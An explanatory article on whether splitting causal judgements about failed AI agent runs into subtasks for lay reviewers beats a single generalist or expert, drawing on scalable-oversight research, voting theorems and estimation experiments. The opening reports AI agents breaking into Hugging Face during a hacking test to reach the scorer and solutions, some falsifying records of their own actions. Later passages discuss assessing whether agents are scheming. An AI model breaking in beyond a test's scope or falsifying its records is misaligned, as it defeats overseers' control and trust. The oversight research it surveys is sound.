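# Splitting Expert Judgements into Subtasks for Non-Expert Reviewers

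## What it means to split a judgement, and what to compare it with

Some judgements about AI systems are hard even for specialists, especially judgements of cause. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then had to judge from the records what had motivated them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Three investigators reached that view in six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and used AI agents that they describe as often unreliable to do much of the reading.

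Few people can make a judgement like that well, and they have little time. One proposal is to split the judgement. An organiser breaks the hard question into simpler ones, gives these to people with little or no training in the field, and combines their answers. We need experiments to find out whether this gives better conclusions than one capable person reading the whole record, and the answer depends a good deal on which conditions the experimenter compares.

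### The parts of a split judgement

Take the claim "step 12 caused this agent's failure". The evidence for it lies in the trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Suppose the agent had to report how much a company's revenue grew last year, and at step 12 it copied a figure from the wrong year's table. A reviewer can read the trace and say yes or no. That answer to the whole question is the verdict, and because it says which step brought about a failure, it is a causal attribution. Or an organiser can put four simpler questions, the subtasks:

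1. Was step 12 wrong, given what the agent knew at the time?
2. Did later steps rely on it?
3. Would the run have succeeded if someone had corrected it?
4. Was there no earlier decisive error, that is, no earlier step whose correction would have turned the failure into success?

The verdict is yes only if all four answers are yes. The questions and this combination rule, "all must hold", make up the decomposition. Other questions need other rules, such as a weighted average for "how good is this report?", where strength in one place can make up for weakness in another. For a chain of reasoning, experimenters often use a weakest-link rule, which rejects a claim if reviewers judge any of its steps invalid.

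Each question guards against a different way of wrongly blaming step 12. If the table carried the wrong label, the agent acted sensibly at step 12 and the error was in the table. If the agent later discarded the figure and fetched a new one, the mistake did no harm. If it also got the percentage wrong at step 20, a correct figure at step 12 would not have made the run succeed. And if it downloaded the wrong annual report at step 3, the error began there and only became visible at step 12. Under this split, an error "caused" the failure only if correcting it alone would have made the run succeed, so an error that merely contributed gets a no. Identifying contributing causes would require different questions.

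The four questions differ greatly in size. A reviewer needs the trace up to step 12 to judge whether that step was wrong, and the rest of the trace to judge whether later steps relied on it. The question about correction concerns a run that never happened. The question about earlier errors repeats the whole problem, because a careful organiser would have to ask the other three questions about each of the eleven preceding steps, which adds as many as 33 subtasks. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, lists three properties of a good split: the parts can be divided further, people can work on each part independently, and the answers fit back together. The running example has the first and third properties but is weak on independence, because a reviewer who sees only a few steps can hardly rule out an earlier cause.

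The wording of a subtask can matter as much as the rule. METR asked AI agents to tag the motives of 100 of the attacking agents, allowing several tags for each. They tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking task solutions or other agents' records. But when they had to name one primary motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to check the tags in detail.

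A list of questions is a decomposition only if it comes with a rule for combining the answers into one verdict. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* also reports the questions METR wants an inquiry into such incidents to cover: which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Its list divides the work among researchers but doesn't include a rule for combining their answers.

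Four kinds of reviewer recur in the experiments. A lay reviewer has no training in the field and is often recruited through an online site. A junior reviewer has some training but little experience of making the judgement. A generalist is a capable person without specialist knowledge who judges the whole question at once. An expert has the specialist knowledge.

### Where the idea comes from

AI researchers came to this through a problem they call scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of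 the skills a task requires. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, narrows it to weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. The 2016 sense best fits splitting judgements among people, because human attention is the scarce resource.

Decomposition is one of several families of proposals. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) lists it alongside feedback from a powerful model and debate between models. None of these is established practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, and its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

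The best-known early version is iterated amplification, a training method described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person who faces a question too large to answer alone writes a subquestion, and a copy of the AI model answers it. After a fixed number of these rounds, she composes an answer from the replies. The model then learns to predict the answers that the person and the copies produce together. At the start its replies are random, so the person does all the work. Once it can answer simple questions, she can use its replies to answer slightly harder ones. It learns to answer those too, and the process repeats.

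All of this assumes that a person who coordinates several copies of the model does better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the model compare usefulness, cost and risk, each of which splits further (construction cost, maintenance, disruption to the city), and a person weighs the results. No mechanical rule could replace that person, because the weighing involves value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. In support of the assumption, they note that human organisations often outperform individuals. Their experiments could not test it, because they covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program did the splitting. They state that the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting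 real-world tasks.

Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation, studied that question with human participants. Its approach, which it called factored cognition, divides the thinking behind a hard question into small, mostly context-free pieces that people can supervise without knowing the whole problem. At first, participants split the work of producing an answer, such as a list in response to "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" In March 2019, Ought switched to splitting the evaluation of answers, so participants judged whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the same question.

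Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for switching from producing answers to evaluating them. First, where experts can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use them. Second, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Third, producing anything interesting piece by piece had required extremely large trees of subquestions. Fourth, evaluations give a machine-learning system a measure of better and worse to learn from, whereas a demonstration shows only one way of doing the job.

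Reviewing a failed agent is an evaluation task, at least once somebody has proposed step 12 as the cause. It is harder than checking a finished Sudoku, though, because the grid contains everything a checker needs, while the agent's trace doesn't show what would have happened if the step had been corrected.

Ought's test of evaluation severely restricted the judge, who had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to pass off a plausible falsehood as true. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new round in which a different judge had to choose between two expert replies. This continued until a judge decided without asking any more questions.

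After some months Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Good strategies for asking questions had not emerged from play, though Ought had hoped they would. Even skilled participants made mistakes, so Ought concluded that several people should answer each subtask and vote. The trees grew large here too. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and never produced an answer to the top-level question. Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a software tool initially meant for forecasters.

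The game's rules prevented anyone from lying about a quotation, so the judge always had some reliable evidence. This made the game easier than real review can be. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents in about 7% of the transcripts had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the cases it found were small tests, but a reviewer who sees only one fragment of a trace would have difficulty noticing a larger falsification.

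There are older doubts about whether hard problems can be divided at all. *AGISF Week 4*, a digest of a 2023 course on AI safety, notes that some tasks must be done in sequence, and cites the 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide crowd of amateur players who had help from masters. The point about sequence applies directly to traces, where the meaning of step 20 depends on step 12. The chess game is weaker evidence because it tested pooling opinions more than splitting questions. The crowd voted on whole moves, and nobody divided the judgement of a position into parts.

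### A comparison that would settle the matter

Suppose a team wants to find out whether the four questions help. It collects failed runs, attaches to each a claim about the cause, and obtains a reference answer that does not depend on any of the reviewers. Four groups then judge the same claims at the same cost. With invented but plausible rates of pay, and 30 dollars to spend on each claim, the arms of the experiment might look like this:

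| Reviewers | What they judge | Hourly pay | What 30 dollars buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reviewers | The four subtasks | $15 | 12 answers of 10 minutes, three per subtask |
| The same lay reviewers | The whole question | $15 | 3 readings of 40 minutes |
| Generalists | The whole question | $45 | 1 reading of 40 minutes |
| Experts | The whole question | $90 | 1 reading of 20 minutes |

Without the lay reviewers who judge the whole question, a good result in the first row would not show whether splitting helped. The claims may have been easy, the recruits may have been able, or three votes may be better than one. To account for the last possibility, the whole-question group needs three votes as well. "The same" lay reviewers should mean the same people judging different claims, assigned at random, because someone who has just answered the four questions about a run comes to the whole question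 prepared.

The generalists represent the likely alternative, in which an organisation hands the trace to a bright colleague. If a generalist does better for the same 30 dollars, there is no reason to use splitting, even if it improves lay reviewers from poor to middling.

Experts' accuracy shows how answerable the question is. If they do badly too, the trace may not contain the answer, and a low score for lay reviewers is then weak evidence about their ability. Twenty minutes may be too short for an expert to do the job properly, so it would be worth adding some expert reviews without a time limit to measure how much the limit reduces accuracy.

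Equal cost is a stricter standard than the one behind iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues only needed the team to do better than a single copy of the model, by any margin and however inefficiently. They acknowledge that dividing a problem can be much less efficient than considering it whole, and that inefficiency matters to a reviewing organisation. The comparison should also count the cost of writing the subtasks. This is almost nothing per run if the same four questions work for a thousand failed runs, but an expert who must read each trace to split it has already done most of the reviewing.

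Researchers use parts of this design under the name sandwiching, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces to Cotra in 2021 and, in an earlier form, to Irving and Askell in 2019. The experimenter picks tasks that specialists can do but that neither unaided non-specialists nor the AI system can, then measures how much some form of help improves the non-specialists' performance. Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed a problem with an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or the same people without it. They can credit the combination because they have both baselines. However, the help they tested was a conversation, and nobody split the question. *Confirmation bias* also notes that in other studies of people working with AI, the benefits vary greatly with the task, so a result about music reviews may not hold for agent traces.

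If the team has a reference answer, it can report precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall, the share of true claims that reviewers accept. Agreement among reviewers is a poorer guide, because reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong answer. Voting does not remove these correlated errors. Researchers measure agreement with kappa or alpha, statistics that correct for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

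Many studies take an expert's opinion as the reference. This is easy, but it counts every disagreement with the expert as a mistake, even when the expert is wrong. The comparison is also circular if the expert who provides the reference is in the expert group. A claim about step 12 is better checked by correcting the step and rerunning the agent from that point several times, since an agent may act differently on each run. METR could not do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

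## How errors in the parts reach the verdict

Suppose that reviewers answer each of the four questions about step 12 correctly 90% of the time, whatever the right answer is, and that their mistakes on different questions are independent. Real reviewers' mistakes rarely are, but this is still the right case to start with because even under these favourable conditions the verdict is much less reliable than the individual answers.

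### Four good answers and a weaker verdict

If step 12 really was the decisive error, the right answer to all four questions is yes, and the reviewers accept the claim only if they get all four right. If they are right 90% of the time on each question, the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, so they reject about a third of the true claims. With k questions and accuracy r on each, they accept a share r^k of true claims. At 90% accuracy, that is 48% for seven questions and 35% for ten.

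If a false claim fails on only one question, perhaps because the agent later threw the figure away, reviewers accept it only if they are wrong on that question and right on the other three. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.073. If the claim fails on two questions, the probability drops to 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.008.

Under the rule "all must hold", reviewers therefore reject many true claims and accept few false ones. They reject a true claim if they make a mistake on any of the four questions. They accept a false claim only if they make a mistake on the one question it fails and answer the other three correctly. If they also make a mistake on another question, they reject the false claim, but for the wrong reason.

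How good this is depends on how many of the claims are true. Ought used precision and recall as measures in its work on arguments about film reviews. Here, recall is 0.656 whatever the share of true claims. If every false claim fails on a single question, precision is 0.90 when half the claims are true and 0.50 when only one in ten is. The second case is closer to the search for a decisive error, since a run of twenty steps contains at most one. However, most of the other nineteen steps would fail on several questions, and reviewers would reject those easily.

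Voting reduces errors considerably. If three reviewers answer each question and the majority decides, the majority is right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), which is 0.972 when r is 0.9. Reviewers then accept 0.972⁴ = 0.893 of the true claims and 0.028 × 0.972³ = 0.026 of the false claims that fail only one question. The twelve lay answers in the imagined budget of 30 dollars per claim are exactly enough for three reviewers to answer each of the four questions.

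The same formula gives the accuracy reviewers need for splitting to match a person who judges the whole. To match a generalist who accepts 75% of true claims, a single reviewer per question must be right with probability 0.75^(1/4), or about 93%. Matching an expert who accepts 85% requires 96%. With three reviewers per question, the required accuracy per reviewer falls to about 84% for the generalist and 88% for the expert, if the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

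These break-even points cover only true claims, and an organiser may care just as much about false ones. Suppose a generalist judges 75% of both true and false claims correctly. Single reviewers who answer each question with 90% accuracy judge 66% of true claims and 93% of near-miss false claims correctly. If half the claims are true, the single reviewers are right 79% of the time, and they do worse than the generalist only when more than about 65% of the claims are true. An experiment that reports only recall could therefore rank the generalist higher when the single reviewers would be better for an organisation that mostly wants to avoid blaming the wrong step.

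### When everyone makes the same mistake

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the independence condition usually fails. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove causes that affect all of them, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or a noisy room. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so more likely that the others are wrong too.

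Reviewers of a trace see almost all the same evidence. If the log records the wrong year for the table the agent used, all three people who answer "Was step 12 wrong?" will read the same false entry.

Suppose that 5% of questions mislead every reviewer, and that this happens independently for each premise. If each reviewer's overall accuracy stays at 90%, their accuracy on the remaining questions must be 0.9 / 0.95, or 94.7%. A majority of three is then right on 99.2% of the remaining questions, but on only 0.95 × 0.992 = 94.2% of all questions. The probability of judging all four premises correctly is therefore 0.942⁴, or 0.79, instead of 0.893.

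| Reviewers per question | True claims accepted, independent errors | False claims accepted, independent errors | True claims accepted, 5% of questions mislead all | False claims accepted, 5% of questions mislead all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.893 | 0.026 | 0.789 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 0.008 | 0.810 | 0.044 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.815 | 0.043 |

Adding reviewers cannot raise the result above 0.95⁴ = 0.815. After the third reviewer per question, all further reviewers together add less than three percentage points. More than half of the false claims that a single reviewer would let through still get through with an unlimited number of reviewers.

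Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved the general result that when all jurors see the same evidence, the probability of a correct majority approaches, as the jury grows, the probability that the evidence is not misleading. That probability is usually below 1. Misleading evidence here means evidence that would lead even the most competent observer to the wrong verdict. To raise the limit, an organiser needs a different kind of evidence, such as a rerun with step 12 corrected.

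An organiser who checks only how often individual reviewers are right would see 90% with or without the misleading questions, but these questions make reviewers wrong together more often. Three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time all miss the same question once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but about fifty times in a thousand if 5% of the questions are misleading. To detect this, the organiser needs reference answers to the subtasks as well as to the whole claim, because without them the fifty cases look like unanimous agreement.

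Adding weaker reviewers can also make a majority less accurate. The theorem assumes that all voters are equally able, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry warns that larger groups can do worse when the new members are less competent. If two people who are right 70% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right 86.8% of the time. Over four questions, the share of true claims accepted falls from 0.656 for the strongest reviewer alone to 0.568 for the three together. An organiser with one good junior reviewer among weaker ones would do better to let her answer alone, or to give her vote more weight.

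Mistakes can also cluster across questions, which has a different effect from clustering across reviewers. If a tired reviewer gets all four questions about the same true claim wrong, she loses one claim, whereas four mistakes spread over four true claims would lose all four. Clustering across questions therefore raises recall. But it often comes from a habit, such as believing whatever explanation the agent gives for its own actions, and a reviewer with that habit may answer yes to all four questions about a false claim.

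### Weighted averages

Organisers commonly use a weighted average to combine the scores on a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. Suppose reviewers score a report on four equally weighted criteria, and each score is typically off by 10 points on a 100-point scale (a standard deviation of 10). If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average is typically off by 10/√4 = 5 points. With three reviewers per criterion instead of one, the typical error falls to 2.9 points.

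Errors cancel less when one criterion dominates. With weights of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the result from one set of scores is typically off by 7.2 points. A bias that the scores share doesn't cancel at all. If confident prose leads everyone to overrate every criterion by 6 points, the average is 6 points too high, however many people score the report.

Averaging the answers would be the wrong rule for step 12, even though it tolerates more reviewer error. Suppose the organiser accepted a claim when at least three of the four answers were yes, rather than all four. Single reviewers who are right 90% of the time would then accept 95% of true claims, up from 66%, but also 75% of the false claims that fail on one question, up from 7%. For example, an error that the agent later discarded meets three of the four conditions even though it didn't cause the failure.

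### Majorities that contradict one another

Voting creates a problem of its own when several people answer several connected questions. Take two of the questions about step 12 and three reviewers, each of whom accepts the claim only if both answers are yes:

| | Was step 12 wrong? | Would correcting it have saved the run? | Did step 12 cause the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
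| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a claim holds only if the answers to two questions are both yes. A majority of reviewers can answer yes to each question while a majority also rejects the claim, even though every reviewer is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. With four questions, three reviewers can all reject the claim, each because of a different question, while the majority answer to every question is yes, so combining the majority answers accepts a claim that every reviewer rejects.

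The same problem arises with numerical answers as with yes-or-no ones. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three economists who each forecast output per worker and the number of workers, then multiply the two to forecast GDP. The median forecasts for the two parts are 106 thousand euros and 26 million workers, which implies a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP forecast is 2,900 billion. Averaging also fails, since the average forecasts for the parts imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, while the average GDP forecast is about 3,016 billion.

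A split review usually hides this contradiction. If each lay reviewer answers only one question, nobody judges the whole claim, so there is no majority opinion on it to compare with the verdict built from the separate answers. The organiser can therefore get a verdict in favour of a claim that three people who had considered all the questions would have rejected two to one.

In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compared voting on the premises, meaning the statements that the subtasks ask about, with voting directly on the conclusion. Assuming that a true answer exists, they proved that premise voting is always better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, premise voting is usually better, but a vote on the conclusion is more reliable in some cases.

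*Democracy and Argument*, a short version by Bovens and Rabinowicz, illustrates the model with a university dean who grants tenure to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. The dean can ask the department to vote on each quality or to vote on tenure directly. The number of voters is odd, and each voter judges each quality correctly with probability p. All mistakes are independent, and a candidate has each quality with probability q.

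Premise voting reaches the right verdict for the right reasons whenever conclusion voting does, and in some further cases too. If more than half of the voters judge both qualities correctly, then more than half judge teaching correctly and more than half judge research correctly. The reverse does not follow, because the people who are right about teaching need not be the people who are right about research. Premise voting is right for the right reasons with probability M², where M is the chance that a majority is right about one quality. For conclusion voting, the probability is the chance that a majority of voters are each right about both qualities. Each voter is right about one quality with probability p, and about both with probability p².

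A verdict can be correct for the wrong reasons. For example, a voter may reject a candidate for poor teaching when his teaching is fine but his research is weak. This can happen only when the candidate is unworthy, and counting such verdicts as correct helps conclusion voting more than premise voting. With three voters, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the formulas show that conclusion voting reaches the correct verdict 73% of the time and premise voting 71%. If only verdicts reached for the right reasons count, the figures are 30% and 42%. At p = 0.9, premise voting does better on both measures, though for verdicts alone the difference is only 97.2% to 96.5%. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that conclusion voting does better relative to premise voting when there are fewer voters, when voters are less able, and when standards are stricter, since stricter standards mean more unworthy candidates.

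If three reviewers, each 90% accurate on every question, answer all four questions and then vote on the claim itself, they accept 72.7% of true claims and 1.5% of near-miss false claims. If they vote on each question separately, they accept 89.3% and 2.6%. Voting by question makes fewer mistakes in total unless less than about 6% of the claims are true.

The gap is much larger with weaker reviewers. People who are right 80% of the time on each question accept only 41% of true claims. A large crowd of them voting on the conclusion would reject nearly every true claim, while the same crowd voting on each question would nearly always be right. For two premises, Bovens and Rabinowicz find this effect when reviewers are right between 50% and 71% of the time on each premise. With four questions, the upper limit rises to 84%, and lay reviewers may well fall within that range.

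Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, extended the result to any number of premises and objected to part of the original comparison. Bovens and Rabinowicz had compared premise voting with a procedure that selects a complete set of answers only if more than half of the voters hold exactly that set, and had counted every case without such a majority as a failure. Hartmann and Sprenger let the most popular set win instead. Among all rules with no built-in leaning towards a particular answer, premise voting was still the most likely to get every answer right, for any group size and any p above one half. But they report that the gains are often small, and that premise voting sometimes endorses a set of answers that hardly anyone in the group holds.

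Reviewers' reasons for their verdict on a failed agent matter because engineers act on them. Suppose the agent wrongly copied a figure at step 12 but later discarded it. If reviewers reject the claim that this step caused the failure because they think the copying was sensible, their verdict is correct, but the mistake stays in the system and could cause harm on the next run. Hartmann and Sprenger make a similar point about a job applicant who is rightly rejected for a wrong reason and can then contest the decision.

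The theorems compare two ways of counting votes, so they don't settle whether splitting beats a generalist. In both procedures the same people consider the same premises, and each person who votes on the conclusion has worked it out from her own answers. The model doesn't include a generalist who reads the trace from start to finish and forms an impression without going through the four questions.

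The model also assumes that a reviewer is equally accurate however many questions she answers. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, instead let people judge either one premise with relatively high accuracy or both with lower accuracy, because judging both requires multitasking. For traces, answering more questions may improve accuracy. A reviewer who has worked through the questions about step 12 knows what the run needed, so she may well be better at judging whether an earlier decisive error exists.

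### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Apart from the poor rule tried for step 12, every mistake so far has been a wrong answer to a reasonable question. A verdict can also be wrong when reviewers answer everything correctly. The organiser may have split the question into parts that do not add up to the whole, or may combine the answers wrongly.

If the split leaves out a necessary question, more accurate answers to the others can make the verdict worse. Suppose the organiser forgets to ask about earlier errors and sends out only the other three questions. If a false claim fails only on the missing question, single reviewers who are 90% accurate accept it with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Three reviewers per question accept it with probability 0.918, and perfect reviewers always accept it. Checking the accuracy of the subtasks would not reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to compare the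 verdicts with a reference answer to the whole question.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a highly capable AI model to break tasks into subtasks that a human-level AI can solve and judge, and to reassemble the results. A separate program checks whether the complete solution is correct, but nobody judges whether it accords with human values. The plan assumes that if the partial solutions accord with human values, the complete solution will too, which the paper calls the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis.

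Their own example shows how this can fail. An AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends. One part of its program asks a person which restaurants he likes, another finds a restaurant that everyone likes, and a third books a table. Each part is harmless, and in the right order they produce one booking, but in the wrong order the agent books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits them all.

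Mai and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent but say it needs testing. The project's page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists a position paper and a talk among its outputs, but no experiment. Their suggestions for making the assumption safer include allowing only simple ways of joining the parts and giving the judge a summary of the complete solution. They also advise against making the subtasks too simple, because the difficult logic then moves into the joining.

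The question about earlier errors illustrates that last point. An organiser could replace it with the 33 questions about the eleven earlier steps, and blame a step only if all three answers about it are yes. Suppose that no earlier step was decisive, and that the reviewer answers each question correctly 90% of the time. If each step was a sensible action that later steps relied on, the reviewer must give two wrong answers about a step to blame it, and the probability of blaming none of the eleven is 0.91. But if each step was a real mistake that later steps relied on and whose correction would not have saved the run, one wrong answer is enough, and the probability falls to 0.39. The combined answer may therefore be much worse than a direct answer to the original question, even though the 33 questions are simpler.

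The level of the split can also change the verdict even when no reviewer changes their mind. Bovens and Rabinowicz noticed that premise voting can give different results depending on how far back in the argument the vote is taken. Suppose one reviewer thinks the decisive error was step 3, another thinks it was step 7, and a third sees no earlier error. If they vote on whether there was an earlier decisive error, two of the three say yes, and the claim about step 12 is rejected. If they vote on each step separately, two of the three clear step 3 and two clear step 7, so the claim is upheld. Bovens and Rabinowicz list this instability among their open questions.

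### Combining uncertain answers

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, examines errors in combining results when more is at stake than one failed run. It considers the plan to have AI agents do the research meant to establish whether the next generation of agents is safe. That research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The paper distinguishes errors in individual pieces of research from errors in combining them, and argues that the assessment can be badly wrong even when each piece is right within its stated uncertainty.

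One natural response is to split the assessment into subtasks that people can check. Existing protocols for this include debate, iterated amplification and a related method called recursive reward modelling. Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to these protocols.

Their first objection is that some subtasks remain matters of judgement. For example, a reviewer might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a model organism (an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it) is to deciding whether the new agent is scheming. Experts can disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment, and a mistake would undermine any assessment that relies on the experiment. The protocols, however, assume that one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly. Whether correcting step 12 would have saved the run is a smaller example of such a judgement.

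The other objection is that the protocols cannot properly recombine probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that the new agent is not scheming. If a reviewer treats the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail, and the true probability of scheming is much higher.

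The paper gives no figures for this, but an invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the odds that the agent is scheming start out even, and each paper doubles the odds that it is not. Ten independent papers take the odds to 1,024 to 1 against scheming, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that an assessor who has read all ten still sees a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are not evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then 0.2 × 50% plus 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%. An assessor who only multiplied the odds would underestimate the probability by a factor of about 100, even if they had read every paper correctly.

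Bowkis and colleagues trace such dependence to AI agents with shared training data and similar designs, to human reviewers with the same biases, and to research methods that many papers have in common. Some of it is easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but a group of papers can be dependent even if every pair in it is independent. An assessor could keep the problem small by relying on a few key papers, but the verdict would then depend on whoever picked them. Bowkis and colleagues mention one possible aid, Bayesian belief networks. These are diagrams that record how the probability of each statement depends on others, though someone still has to know about a dependence to draw it.

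This second objection is weaker against step 12 than against a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that recombination is straightforward when a protocol breaks a claim into a deductive argument, as debate does, and "all must hold" is a deductive rule. If the four answers are correct, so is the verdict. Recombination is harder when the organiser wants a probability. If four premises are each 90% probable, the claim has a probability of 0.656 if they are independent, but it can be as high as 0.9 if they are always all true or all false together, and as low as 0.6 if no two are ever false at once. The organiser cannot tell from the four separate answers where in that range the claim lies.

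They concede that splitting is still useful as long as people find it easier to judge each subtask correctly than to judge the main task. They call it an open question how far this holds for AI safety research.

For a weighted average, this condition is about right. If the whole is the average of its parts, the typical error of the average can't exceed the largest typical error among the parts, even when all the errors are perfectly correlated. Under "all must hold", the condition is too weak. Someone who accepts 75% of true claims when judging the whole, and who is right 90% of the time on each of four parts, finds every part easier but accepts fewer true claims after the split. To avoid this loss, the reviewer has to be right more than 93% of the time on each part, or the organiser has to pay for several reviewers whose mistakes differ.

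Only experiments can establish whether real subtasks are that much easier. Bowkis and colleagues suggest sandwiching experiments, including some in which the parts depend on one another in complicated ways, because a protocol that works on independent parts may still fail when the parts are interdependent in this way.

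## Estimates and small tasks: experiments on human judgement

Psychologists have compared whole and split judgements since at least the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers that the researchers could look up in an almanac. In most of these experiments one person answers all the parts, so they test whether splitting a question makes it easier, but not the effect of dividing the parts among reviewers.

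### Guessing a number whole or in factors

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked students at the Wharton School, a business school, to estimate five quantities. Four were the numbers of American families, high-school dropouts and packs of Polaroid colour film, and the pounds of tobacco the country produced. The fifth was the number of handwritten postcards sent to a Philadelphia radio station in 1972, when the station and a chewing-gum company offered a free rock concert to the local high school that sent in the most cards advertising the gum. The station received 66.5 million.

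The study had 151 participants in three groups. The researchers randomly assigned half of each class to guess each total directly and the other half to estimate its factors. For the postcards, the factors were the population of the Philadelphia area, the share of people in high school, the share of those students who took part, and the number of cards per participating student. The researchers then multiplied the estimates.

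They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and a perfect guess has a ratio of 1. These are the median ratios, with the whole guess first and the split estimate second:

| Quantity | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
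| Dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Polaroid film | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Tobacco | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Splitting did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in one. It was especially good at preventing huge errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of the estimates made without splitting were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those made with it. Splitting made little difference to estimates of the number of families, which students could already guess quite well.

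A comment under *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post about forecasting, suggests that splitting a question may help partly because it usually makes people think for longer. The third group's results fit this explanation. The researchers told everyone in it to use the full 15 minutes, and its whole guesses were much better than the first group's (a ratio of 9 for tobacco instead of 103), which left less for splitting to improve. But the wording and order of the questions also changed, so time may not be the reason.

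### One estimate in full

Armstrong and colleagues give no true values for the factors in the postcard question. Suppose they were 5 million people, 7% of them in high school, 19% of those taking part, and 1,000 cards each, which multiply to 66.5 million. Two imaginary students might estimate them like this:

| Factor | Assumed true value | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5 million | 4 million | 4 million |
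| In high school | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| Took part | 19% | 30% | 10% |
| Cards per participant | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 66.5 million | 6 million | 1 million |
| Error ratio | 1 | 11 | 66.5 |

Both students underestimate the number of cards per participant by a factor of 20. Student A overestimates the two percentages, which partly offsets this error. Student B underestimates everything, and the other three errors, each no larger than a factor of two, together make B's total another 3.3 times too small.

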